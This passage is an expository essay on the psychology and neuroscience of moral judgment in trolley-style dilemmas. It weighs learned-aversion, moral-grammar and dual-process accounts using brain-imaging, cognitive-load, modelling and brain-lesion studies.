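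The unusual trips distinguish the two kinds of value. Suppose the left-hand picture normally leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone, where the participant earns a shock. If he relies on stored values, the left-hand picture now looks bad and he switches to the other one. If he forecasts, he realises that the other picture normally leads to yellow, so he sticks with the left.

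People used both forecasts and stored values, but the balance depended on who would be shocked. On a scale from 0 (entirely stored values) to 1 (entirely forecasts), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. Most of the difference came from what they did after a shock. They were quicker to abandon a picture that had just led to a shock for the stranger, even if it had done so by an unusual route.

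One explanation is that people made less effort for a stranger, since forecasting is harder work. Lockwood and colleagues think this is unlikely because participants took just as long to decide, and responded to the absence of a shock in the same way, whoever was at risk, but they accept that their evidence doesn't rule it out. The researchers had designed the task so that both strategies led to about the same number of shocks, so the stranger was no worse off.

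Participants had also filled in the part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale that measures acceptance of instrumental harm. Those who rejected such harm more strongly relied more on stored values when the stranger was at risk (r = 0.37). Cushman's and Crockett's theories would predict this, but the evidence is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and, with 36 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.62.

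Another exploratory result fits the theory less well. Participants judged 23 violent acts that differed in how unpleasant they would be to perform and how much suffering they would cause. If stored values produce action aversion, the people who relied on them most should have been swayed most by how unpleasant the acts were. Lockwood and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, but those people were swayed more by the victim's suffering. The researchers point out that in their task a stored value changes immediately after someone gets hurt, so relying on it may partly reflect sensitivity to suffering. That is reasonable, but it also means the task may not measure what stops people on the footbridge. Participants learned to dislike an abstract picture within the hour, whereas a dislike of shoving people goes back to childhood.

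### Rules before feelings

In the learned-value account, the feeling helps produce the judgment. John Mikhail and Marc Hauser have argued that the judgment comes before the feeling. In their view, people have an unconscious moral grammar, like the grammar that lets them recognize a badly formed sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. People work out who did what to whom and whether it was intended, then apply a rule to reach a verdict.

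One candidate for such a rule is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may cause a harm as an unavoidable side effect of doing enough good, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm. The doctrine permits flipping the switch but forbids pushing the man. If Mikhail and Hauser are right, the horror people feel in the footbridge case results from their verdict, so numbing it would not change the verdict.

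Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon took a position between the two in 2006. They argued that people do rely on rules like this one, but that feeling gives some rules more force than others. Parking on a double yellow line and shoving someone off a bridge both break a rule, but only the shove is likely to make the person who does it feel sick. On this view, taking away the feeling would weaken the rule's influence without removing the rule.

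The pretend-violence experiments count against the idea that emotion only follows a moral judgment. Participants knew that hitting a plastic pipe would hurt nobody, so they had little reason to judge it wrong, yet their bodies reacted. This shows that the feeling can arise without a judgment, but not that it causes one. As evidence that emotion does affect judgment, Miller and Cushman cite studies in which stress made people condemn sacrifices more, while a funny video or an anti-anxiety drug made them more accepting. If emotion came only after judgment, changing people's emotions beforehand should not have changed their judgments.

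Brain research gives the idea of a moral grammar little direct support either. Greene and Young (2020) report that none of the brain systems known to shape moral thinking appears to be specifically moral. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since people could apply moral rules with the same machinery they use for other rules. Crockett accepts that people must turn a story into a structure of acts and results before they can evaluate it, as in the grammar account, but she objects that the account doesn't explain how they then attach values to that structure and combine them.

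An account based on rules better explains why people condemn harmful acts that don't resemble past violence. Ayars gives the example of killing one person by poisoning his drink in order to save five. Most people have often put things in drinks without causing harm, so on the learned-value account the movement should have no negative value, but people still condemn the poisoning. Defenders of that account can reply that the negative value belongs to a more abstract act, such as "poison a person" or "kill a person". But their theory is then hard to tell apart from Nichols and Mallon's, because a bad feeling attached to the idea of killing people works much like a rule against killing that is backed by feeling. Cushman himself allows that people may follow explicit rules partly because following them has had good results in the past.

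Ayars also argues that an aversion isn't enough for a moral judgment. A trainee nurse may come to hate giving injections after seeing patients flinch, but she doesn't conclude that injections are wrong. A rule is an obvious candidate for what separates the acts she dislikes from the ones she condemns. Miller and Cushman accept that a rule can sometimes lead to a moral judgment without an aversion. Anyone who hears that a man has murdered a stranger for his money can judge it very wrong just by knowing that murder is forbidden. Miller and Cushman suspect that the aversion matters most when it is unclear whether an act is wrong, as in sacrificial dilemmas.

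If people judge by learned values rather than rules, those with different histories should judge differently. This prediction would best separate the two explanations, but it had little evidence behind it when Ayars was writing. Cushman suggests a related test of whether people think it worse to push someone to his death with their hands than with their buttocks. The force and contact are the same, but only pushing with the hands is a common way of hurting people. Dillon and Cushman's experiment on usual and unusual methods came close to this test, but it measured blood pressure, not moral judgment.

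Even a test of people's histories might be hard to interpret, because stored values depend on the situation. A boxer has punched hundreds of people, most of whom got up and shook his hand, so the theory seems to predict that he would mind punching someone less than other people do. But he might have learned only that punching is fine in a ring.

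## Emotion against calculation: the evidence and how it is measured

Dual-process theory is older than the learned-value account, and its supporters first defended it with brain scans and response times. If a quick feeling competes with a slower calculation in the footbridge case, brain regions associated with emotion should be more active than in the switch case. The minority who approve of pushing should also take longer to answer, because they must overcome that feeling.

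### Brain scans and response times

Greene and four colleagues tested both predictions in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). In each of two experiments, nine students lay in a scanner and judged whether the action proposed in each of 60 dilemmas was "appropriate". Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The researchers divided the moral ones into personal and impersonal. In a personal dilemma, the action would probably do serious bodily harm to particular people, and the harm wouldn't come from redirecting an existing threat. The footbridge case and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat are personal, while the switch case and keeping the money from a lost wallet are impersonal.

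In both experiments, personal dilemmas produced more activity in three areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion. Areas associated with working memory (holding information in mind) were less active, although one of them showed no difference in the second experiment. Participants in that experiment also took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, but there was no reliable difference for the other dilemmas. The researchers compared this delay to the Stroop task, in which people struggle to say "green" when they see the word "red" in green ink.

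The response times later turned out to be weak evidence. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), Quinlan and Cohen, two critics of the theory, describe a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues. Fewer than 5% of participants approved of the actions proposed in a few of the personal dilemmas, and people presumably reject such actions quickly. When McGuire and colleagues removed these dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared. Participants were slower to judge personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, whatever they answered.

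The scans are also hard to interpret because the brain areas that were more active during personal dilemmas have several functions. Researchers now treat these areas as part of the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander. According to one study that Quinlan and Cohen cite, this network responds to how much detail people are holding in mind rather than to how emotional it is. The footbridge story may therefore have produced more activity because it is more vivid. The 2001 experiments also compared kinds of story rather than kinds of answer, so they couldn't show that the people who refused to push had felt more than the people who agreed.

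In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues compared people's brain activity when they gave different answers. When people approved of a personal harm for the greater good, they had more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than when they rejected it. This region, toward the side of the frontal lobes, helps with abstract reasoning and self-control. Difficult personal dilemmas produced more activity than easier ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict between possible responses.

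This fits the idea that approving of the push takes effort. But the brake claim depends most on a matching increase in emotional activity when people refused, and the study reported none. An area associated with emotion was instead more active when people approved. The researchers accepted that this challenged any simple pairing of utilitarian responses with cognition and other responses with emotion.

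### Distracting people while they judge

Brain scans show only what accompanies a judgment, so in 2008 Greene and other colleagues tried to test what causes it by interfering with people's reasoning. Participants read personal dilemmas on a screen while digits scrolled past underneath. In one condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5, extra work that psychologists call cognitive load. If people need effort to approve of the push but not to reject it, load should affect only the approvals.

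Cognitive load slowed people's utilitarian responses but not their deontological ones. The theory also predicts fewer utilitarian responses under load, but their number didn't fall. If people had been using effort to overcome an aversion, we'd expect some of those who were distracted to fail and refuse to push.

Later experiments produced conflicting results. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people memorize patterns of dots while judging dilemmas. The harder patterns made them less willing to kill one person to save five, but not to save 500. Critics pointed out that the number of lives made a difference only to people memorizing the harder patterns, which is odd if responding to numbers takes effort. Tinghög and colleagues then tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither cognitive load nor time pressure changed how many approved of the sacrifice.

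A meta-analysis published in 2024 pooled 68 studies from 44 papers, with 14,003 participants. It covered four ways of changing how much people think:

- cognitive load
- depletion, such as keeping people awake or putting them under stress
- induction, such as telling people to think carefully or to go with their first instinct
- time pressure or enforced delay

People with more opportunity to think gave slightly more utilitarian judgments, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Even if the difference is real, the average person in the group with more opportunity to think was more utilitarian than only about 52% of the other group.

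Many of these studies used impersonal dilemmas, which shouldn't provoke much emotion, but the effect was no larger in studies that used only personal dilemmas (0.03), or only personal dilemmas on which people disagree (0.05). Some of the manipulations may also have failed. Studies that confirmed theirs had worked found a significant effect of 0.11, though this wasn't reliably different from the effect in the other studies. Small studies with results that contradict the theory seem to be missing from the published literature. One correction for this lowers the overall effect to −0.02, and another, which tends to overcorrect, lowers it to −0.11. The results varied much more than chance would explain, so thinking may matter in some circumstances, but nobody has shown convincingly which ones.

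An experiment by Bago and De Neys is stronger evidence against the idea that people start with a refusal and then reason their way out of it. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then thought about the dilemma and answered again. Most people who ended up approving of the sacrifice had approved of it from the start. Participants gave a utilitarian response both times in about 74% of cases, and switched from a deontological response to a utilitarian one in only about 11%.

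These experiments are much better evidence about calculation than about aversion. Memorizing dots is supposed to make it harder to compare one death with five, not to change how unpleasant pushing feels. If that comparison is easy, as it seems to be, memorizing dots won't have much effect even if an aversion to pushing strongly affects people's answers.

### How the brain combines feeling and outcome

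Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, studied the two influences more directly by asking about them separately. They scanned 35 people who read 48 sacrificial dilemmas. After each one, participants answered one of three questions, which they didn't see until they had read the story:

1. Which option would produce better results?
2. Which option would they feel worse about doing?
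3. Which option was more morally acceptable?

The researchers then found that other participants' average answers to each of the first two questions helped predict how acceptable a person found a sacrifice. People found it more acceptable when others thought it would produce better results, and less acceptable when others said they would feel worse about doing it. Across the dilemmas, acceptability correlated at 0.52 with better results and −0.60 with feeling worse.

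Because the ratings came from different people, the results can't be due to participants trying to be consistent. The results still don't show that feeling affects judgment, because people may feel worse about pushing if they already think it is wrong.

The response times also fit the theory poorly. People took an average of 4.1 seconds to say which option would produce better results, 4.5 seconds to say which was more acceptable and 5.1 seconds to say which would feel worse. People may have a feeling faster than they can report it, so these times don't show that emotion is slow, but they don't support the idea that working out the consequences is slow either.

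Shenhav and Greene focused mainly on two brain regions. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to emotionally important things, was more active when people said they would feel worse about the sacrifice and when they judged it less acceptable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, was more active when people made an overall moral judgment than when they judged only their feelings or only the results. Its activity was most closely tied to the amygdala's when people judged their feelings, and least closely when they judged results.

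The researchers concluded that the amygdala supplies a negative reaction to the harmful act and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) weighs it against the expected outcome. This resembles the weighted sum of learned and forecast values, and it doesn't require either side to be faster. The evidence for the amygdala is fairly thin, though. Its link with feeling worse was clear only on the left side of the brain and its link with acceptability only on the right, although a looser statistical test found some overlap on the left.

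Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, object to the view that the vmPFC only combines feelings with other information. If that were so, they argue, damage to the region should let the raw aversion affect judgment directly and make people less willing to push, but patients with vmPFC damage give more utilitarian responses than other people. Shenhav and Greene had already proposed that the aversion can affect a judgment only through the vmPFC, while explicit reasoning about outcomes can affect it by another route. That would explain the patients' responses, but Shenhav and Greene proposed it partly for that purpose and said it needed further testing.

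Hu and Jiang themselves think the vmPFC helps create the aversion by comparing the act with a principle, such as not killing innocent people, and can later weaken it by reconsidering the act in context. The pretend-violence experiments are hard to explain on this view, because people's bodies reacted to acts that broke no such principle. Which view is right matters less for the brake claim, because vmPFC damage removes the aversion's influence on both views.

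There is also some physiological evidence. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a 2012 review, cites a study by Moretto and colleagues in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to sacrificial dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm. This is another correlation, but it links refusal to arousal rather than to a brain area with several functions.

### Could any result refute the theory?

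Quinlan and Cohen argue that, beyond the weak evidence, the reasoning behind these studies is circular. Researchers call approval of the push "utilitarian", find out which brain areas are active when people approve, and then describe those areas as the source of utilitarian reasoning. To infer someone's reasoning from a yes or no, researchers have to assume that people consider only consequences or rules, that each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of participants approve of the push, it could be that half are utilitarians, but everyone may also be choosing at random.

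They also object that the theory leaves open how feeling and calculation compete. If whichever finishes first determines the answer, a conflict between them wouldn't slow anyone down. If the brain waits for both to finish, a conflict should slow refusals as much as approvals. The original prediction, that only approvals would be slow, needs a further assumption, such as that the feeling determines the answer unless reasoning overrules it. Bago and De Neys's results count against that version of the theory.

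These are good objections, but Quinlan and Cohen go too far when they call the theory unfalsifiable, because they also argue that its predictions about load and response time have mostly failed. It would be fairer to say that its defenders have had too much freedom to explain failures away.

Not all of the defenders' changes have been evasions. When McGuire and colleagues published their reanalysis, Greene accepted most of it, but replied that the important comparison was between utilitarian and deontological judgments rather than personal and impersonal dilemmas, and that the load experiment was better evidence. Quinlan and Cohen treat this as changing the criterion after the fact. But Greene and his colleagues had called the personal and impersonal categories a preliminary "first cut" in 2001, so replacing them later isn't very suspicious. The load experiment was a poor replacement, though,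 given how later load experiments turned out.

Cushman's version of the theory replaces the contrast between emotion and reason with a competition between stored values and forecasts. Quinlan and Cohen say this version is just as imprecise. That is true of most of the work on trolley cases, but Lockwood and colleagues fitted a precise mathematical model to people's choices about electric shocks, so the idea can at least be stated in a testable form.

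Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop. On this view, people decide through a single process of comparing how much they value each option. Their sense of these values is noisy, so they gather evidence until one option seems clearly better. The closer the values are, the slower and less consistent the choices. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model explains more than 90% of the variation in choices and response times across experiments.

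However, the model can explain the footbridge case only by assuming a bias toward doing nothing, which personal force makes stronger. This describes people's reluctance to push more precisely, but it doesn't explain where the reluctance comes from. It could well come from an aversion to pushing people.

The brake claim can therefore be true even if moral judgment doesn't involve a fast process and a slow one. The aversion only has to affect the judgment, whether or not it arrives before the calculation and whether or not the calculation takes effort. A woman who sees immediately that five lives are more than one can still be put off by the thought of shoving someone.

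There is now little reason to believe the original theory's predictions about when the brake will fail. The theory implies that a general with plenty of time should be more willing than a hurried one to make a horrible sacrifice, and that tired or distracted people should be more restrained. The remaining evidence for the brake comes from research on feelings themselves, such as studies of bodily reactions to pretend violence and of how drugs and mood affect judgment.

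### Why a yes or no isn't enough

People may approve of the push because they care strongly about outcomes or because they feel little aversion to causing harm. Researchers can't tell which if they record only approval.

Approval doesn't show much about her principles either. Kahane suspected that most people who approve of a sacrifice don't think it is required. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, tested this with the switch case in online studies of 100 people each. In their first study, 70% of one group said it was acceptable to divert the trolley from five people to one, but only 36% of a separate group said it was required. When the side track was empty, 92% said diverting it was required, so people do think some rescues are required. Only 28% thought it acceptable to divert the trolley from one person to another, although classical utilitarianism treats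 the two outcomes as equally good.

Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski introduced to this field in 2013, uses pairs of stories to try to separate concern for outcomes from rejection of harm. In one story the harm brings a greater good, as when pushing a man off a bridge saves five people. In the other it doesn't, as when pushing him saves five suitcases. Someone who cares about outcomes should answer the two differently, while someone who rejects harm whatever the outcome should say no to both.

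The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, which happens with probability 1 − U, rejection of harm decides the answer with probability D. If neither does, she accepts the harm. She therefore rejects a harm that brings a greater good with probability (1 − U) × D, and rejects one that doesn't with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the first from the second leaves U, and D follows:

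U = P(reject | harm brings no greater good) − P(reject | harm brings a greater good)

D = P(reject | harm brings a greater good) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the harms that bring no greater good and 50% of those that do. Her U is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and her D is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Ben rejects 50% of the first kind and 30% of the second. His U is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and his D is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

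| Person | Rejects harm with no greater good | Rejects harm for a greater good | Accepts sacrifices | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Clara, who cares only about outcomes but makes mistakes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Ben has only half Anna's concern for outcomes, but an ordinary study would rate him as more utilitarian because he accepts 70% of the sacrifices and she accepts 50%. He accepts more because he is much less inclined to reject harm, whether or not it helps anyone. This matters a lot for research on psychopathic traits, where the question is whether people who accept sacrifices care about those they would save.

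Clara illustrates one of Quinlan and Cohen's objections. She has no aversion to harm as such and always wants the best outcome, but she misreads the story or presses the wrong key 10% of the time. The method doesn't account for mistakes, so it gives her a D of 0.50. She would get the same D however often she made mistakes, as long as her error rate was below 50% and the same in both kinds of story. A moderate D is therefore not good evidence that someone has any aversion to harm.

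### Reluctance to harm and reluctance to act

Process dissociation also cannot distinguish people who dislike hurting others from people who dislike getting involved in anything, because in both kinds of story, rejecting the harm means doing nothing.

The CNI model (Gawronski et al., 2017) addresses this by adding stories in which a moral norm calls for action. For example, a stranger may be about to push the man off the bridge, and the participant has to decide whether to intervene. Each story has four versions, because the norm can either forbid or call for action, and acting can have better or worse consequences than doing nothing.

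The model uses people's answers to estimate their sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). In the model, a person answers based on consequences with probability C. If they don't, they answer based on norms with probability N, and if they use neither, they choose to do nothing with probability I.

In the stories that process dissociation uses, C plays the same role as U, and D is equal to N + (1 − N) × I. Anna's D of 0.83 could therefore have more than one explanation. She might have an N of 0.67 and no general preference for inaction or action (I = 0.50), or she might not care about norms at all (N = 0) and strongly prefer inaction (I = 0.83). Now suppose a stranger is about to push the man to save the five. Stopping him would respect the norm against killing, but four more people would die. With the same C of 0.40, the model predicts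 that Anna would intervene 50% of the time if she cares about norms, but only 10% of the time if she just prefers inaction.

The difference matters for the brake claim because an aversion to harming people would mainly discourage violent acts, whereas a general reluctance to act would also discourage people from pulling a stranger out of a pond.

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin published a detailed criticism of the model in 2020. They argued that a preference for inaction partly explains deontological judgment, rather than being an alternative to it, since many deontological rules forbid doing harm but permit letting it happen. They also argued that participants may not accept the researchers' assumptions about which outcome is better or what the norms require. The model relies on answers that seem to go against both consequences and norms, and these may come from participants who understood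 the story differently than the researchers did.

Gawronski and colleagues replied later that year that Baron and Goodwin had misunderstood parts of the model and had confused a pattern in people's answers with the mental process that produces it. They also said the critics' reanalyses had not used the CNI model, and that proper analyses gave consistent results. But they conceded that they needed to describe the three estimates more precisely and pay more attention to the details of individual dilemmas.

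The reply is reasonable on the first point. Even if deontological rules favor inaction, it is useful to know whether someone refuses to push because of the harm or because she would rather not do anything. The point about participants' assumptions is more worrying, and it also applies to process dissociation. Ben's low U depends on his accepting half of the harms that supposedly bring no greater good. If he imagined benefits that the researchers hadn't intended, and would otherwise have rejected 90% of those harms, his U would be 0.60 instead of 0.20. His measured concern for outcomes would then be higher than Anna's instead of half of hers.

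Neither method measures emotion, since D and N describe patterns in people's answers that could come from aversion, a calm belief in rights or concern for reputation. Researchers still need separate evidence about what people feel to tell these apart.

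## Patients with brain damage that blunts or strengthens the aversion

Some of that separate evidence comes from people with brain damage, because relatives, doctors and laboratory tests can establish how little they feel without using trolley problems. The most useful patients have damage to the vmPFC, often from a burst blood vessel or tumor surgery. They usually reason about as well as other people but show little guilt or sympathy. If an aversion to causing harm stops people pushing the man off the footbridge, these patients should be more willing to push him.

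Mikhail and Hauser's theory of moral grammar predicts that blunting or strengthening the aversion will not change patients' moral judgments, since it holds that the aversion results from the judgment. Hauser co-authored the best-known test of this prediction, and the result counted against his view.

### Six patients and fifty scenarios

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain, acquired as adults. They compared these patients with 12 healthy people and with 12 patients whose brain damage was outside the areas that researchers consider most important for emotion. Including the other patients helps rule out the possibility that any brain injury would change people's judgments.

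Every participant read 50 short scenarios adapted from those Greene's group had used in the brain scanner. Eighteen were non-moral, 11 were impersonal moral and 21 were personal moral. Each ended by asking whether the participant would take a particular action to achieve a goal, and yes always meant taking it.

The researchers then divided the personal scenarios by how the two comparison groups had answered. In eight, which they called low-conflict, everyone in those groups gave the same answer, apart from one person in one scenario. One of these is about whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. People disagreed about the other 13, the high-conflict scenarios, such as whether to smother a baby to save several people.

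| Scenarios | Number | Patients' odds of saying yes, relative to healthy people | Patients' odds of saying yes, relative to people with other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Impersonal | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All personal | 21 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| High-conflict personal | 13 | 4.70 | 5.38 |
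| Low-conflict personal | 8 | All six patients always said no | All six patients always said no |

The odds of a yes are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If a healthy person said yes to a scenario half the time, a patient with odds 4.70 times as high would say yes about 82% of the time. In each of the 13 high-conflict scenarios, a larger share of patients said yes than in either comparison group.

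We would expect this if the damage had released a brake. The patients still refused all the harms in the low-conflict scenarios, so they hadn't become more willing to do harm in general. But there were only six of them, and their difference from healthy people in the high-conflict scenarios only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons).

Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007) reported a similar result in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, which tested seven patients and 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing than the healthy people to accept personal violations, and quicker to do so, but the two groups judged impersonal and non-moral dilemmas similarly. The patients' speed fits the claim that aversion acts as a brake, because someone with no aversion to overcome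 has less reason to hesitate.

Koenigs and colleagues had shown that their patients reacted weakly to disturbing pictures, but hadn't measured their reactions to the dilemmas. Moretto and colleagues measured patients' reactions to dilemmas in 2010. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, patients with vmPFC damage endorsed harm without first showing the skin responses that healthy people have. The review also cites supporting evidence from a 2011 study by Thomas and colleagues on judgments about harming relatives to save strangers.

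*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a paper on people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, lists ten studies of patients with vmPFC damage, frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia. It reports that all three groups are more likely than other people to endorse the sacrifice in high-conflict dilemmas, and attributes this to reduced empathy for the victim.

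Lesion studies can't easily show whether that explanation is right or whether the patients have lost their distress at the act itself, because vmPFC damage affects many feelings at once. But if the patients had stopped caring what happened to anyone, they would have had no reason to save the larger group either. They approved of more sacrifices, so the damage seems to have weakened what counts against the harm more than what counts for it.

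### Are the patients really being utilitarian?

Agreeing to a harm is a utilitarian response only if the harm would save more people. In *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel (2008) reported that five professional moral philosophers, who had classified the scenarios by their content, judged that only 45% of the impersonal scenarios and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. They counted eight of the 13 high-conflict scenarios and two of the low-conflict ones as pure cases of such a choice.

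Kahane and Shackel also pointed out that healthy people had rated the low-conflict scenarios as about as emotional as the high-conflict ones, so a loss of emotion doesn't clearly explain why the patients gave unusual answers only in the high-conflict ones. They also objected to the suggestion by Koenigs and colleagues that the patients fall back on explicit social norms, since smothering a baby violates a very familiar norm.

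Koenigs and colleagues answered the main objection by reanalyzing their data with the philosophers' classification. In the 15 scenarios with a utilitarian option, the vmPFC patients chose it 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other patients. In nine more scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the vmPFC patients approved of the proposed action 6% of the time, compared with 2% for healthy people and 10% for the other patients.

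This is a good reply, and the self-interest scenarios strengthen it. The patients accepted more harm that saves others without clearly accepting more selfish harm, as the brake claim requires. However, with six patients and nine scenarios, 6% is only about three answers, so the study could have missed a modest rise in selfishness.

On the emotional ratings, Koenigs and colleagues replied that the low-conflict harms are upsetting but obviously wrong, so the patients can reject them using rules they learned long ago, such as not hurting people for selfish reasons. This fits Nichols and Mallon's view that feeling gives a rule extra force. A rule against abandoning babies may not need much force when the only reason to break it is convenience, whereas breaking the rule against smothering them would save several lives.

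This does not make the patients utilitarians by conviction. They still turned down 29% of the utilitarian options, and they unanimously rejected the harm in both of the low-conflict scenarios that the philosophers counted as choices between utilitarian and non-utilitarian options. Someone who cared only about the total number of lives would presumably have gone against common opinion more often.

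### What the patients keep and what they lose

A neuropsychologist who didn't know Koenigs and colleagues' hypothesis rated the six patients' guilt, empathy and embarrassment from interviews and family reports. Five were severely impaired in all three. The sixth was moderately impaired in empathy and embarrassment and mildly impaired in guilt.

Most of their scores on tests of memory, language and reasoning, however, were in the normal range. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews what such patients can and can't do, and some of the entries below come from it.

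| Capacity | Condition after vmPFC damage in adulthood |
|---|---|
| General intelligence | Largely intact (IQs from 84 to 143 among the six patients of Koenigs and colleagues) |
| Knowledge of social and moral rules | Intact when someone asks about it, but patients often fail to apply it in daily life |
| Refusal of harm that brings no greater good | Intact |
| Guilt, empathy and embarrassment | Usually severely impaired |
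| Bodily reactions to emotional pictures | Weak |
| Condemnation of failed attempts to harm | Weak |
| Patience for larger rewards later | Weak |
| Control of anger | Poor when someone provokes them |

A person can know a rule without feeling its force when it applies. The review describes patients who told strangers inappropriately personal things without embarrassment, but felt normally embarrassed when they later watched themselves on video. Their knowledge of the norm and their capacity for embarrassment hadn't stopped them during the conversation.

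Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found a less obvious impairment. They compared nine patients with vmPFC damage, seven patients with other brain damage and eight healthy people. Participants read about ordinary situations in which someone either did or didn't intend harm, and either did or didn't cause it. For example, someone might put sugar in a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

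The vmPFC patients rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible than the other groups did. All nine rated these attempts as more permissible than accidents that hurt someone, which is the reverse of how most people judge. They judged accidents, successful attempts and harmless acts about normally. They still rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, so they had noticed the bad intention.

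Young and colleagues think the patients have trouble reacting emotionally to things they must infer or imagine, such as another person's intention. The patients may react normally, or even too strongly, to things that actually happen to them, such as losing money. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's emotions during the task.

If it is right, it matters a lot for the brake claim, because everything in a sacrificial dilemma is imaginary. A patient who feels nothing at the thought of pushing a man off a bridge might still recoil when her hands are on his back. However, the patients in both studies reacted weakly to pictures of mutilated bodies, which don't take much imagination. That makes it less likely that a real victim would bring the aversion back, though seeing a photograph is still very different from facing a real person.

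### Anger at unfair offers

People with vmPFC damage clearly still have emotions, as their behavior in the Ultimatum Game shows. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who wanted to maximize the players' combined money would accept every offer, but patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair ones more often than other people do.

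*The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain these results. The patients choose the utilitarian option in the dilemmas, seemingly because they feel too little, but turn it down in the game because they feel too much.

Koenigs and colleagues had already offered a different explanation in their 2007 paper: the damage blunts social emotions, such as compassion and guilt, and makes people bad at controlling their anger when frustrated. The first effect would explain the patients' responses to the dilemmas, which call on concern for others, and the second would explain their responses to a stingy offer, which is a personal provocation. This explanation is reasonable, since relatives and doctors also describe these patients as generally emotionally flat but short-tempered.

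However, the game also differs from the dilemmas in that the money is real and the deaths are imaginary. If the patients lack feeling only for other people, they should push a real man off a real bridge more readily than people without the damage would, but if they lack feeling only for imaginary events, they might not. Comparing the game with the dilemmas can't settle which explanation is right, because the two differ in both respects.

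The game makes it hard to see the patients as cold calculators, because they give up money out of anger. They also choose badly for themselves in a card game that psychologists use to study gambling. Healthy people learn to avoid the decks that pay large prizes but lose more money in the long run, while patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing them. Losing their social emotions hasn't made them generally good at weighing consequences.

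### Damage in childhood

The patients in these studies had grown up with a working vmPFC, so they had years to learn which acts hurt people and which acts other people condemn. Phineas Gage, whose frontal lobes were pierced by an iron rod in 1848, is the famous example of damage in adulthood. According to his doctor, John Harlow, he had been a shrewd and energetic businessman. After the accident he was fitful and irreverent and abandoned his plans as soon as he made them, but he also became very fond of children, horses and dogs. Most of what we know about these changes comes from a report Harlow published twenty years after the accident, so the details may be unreliable.

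Damage in childhood can have worse effects on conduct than damage in adulthood. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review of brain research on morality, reports that damage to the vmPFC and a neighboring area before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behavior. It can also make people insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, and repeated attempts to correct their behavior fail. The University of Iowa's press release *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes research concluding that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral competence.

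This contrast may explain why adults with vmPFC damage still refuse to abandon a baby for convenience. They learned the rule against it when they could feel why it mattered, and they kept it after the damage. A child with the same damage may never learn the rule properly, as the learned-value account would predict if the vmPFC helps attach bad feelings to harmful acts.

If a missing aversion causes antisocial behavior, which isn't utilitarian, the aversion must restrain selfish harm at least as much as harm for the greater good. But people who can't take future consequences into account will get into a lot of trouble even if they dislike hurting others, so we can't attribute all of their bad behavior to a missing aversion.

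### Frontotemporal dementia

Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. An early symptom is a loss of appropriate emotional reactions, so a patient may seem undisturbed by losing his job. Several studies have found that these patients give more utilitarian responses than other people to personal dilemmas, but not to impersonal ones.

Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, gave a Dutch translation of the same 50 scenarios to 13 patients and 19 healthy people. The patients answered the high-conflict scenarios normally but accepted more of the harms in the low-conflict ones, the reverse of what Koenigs and colleagues had found.

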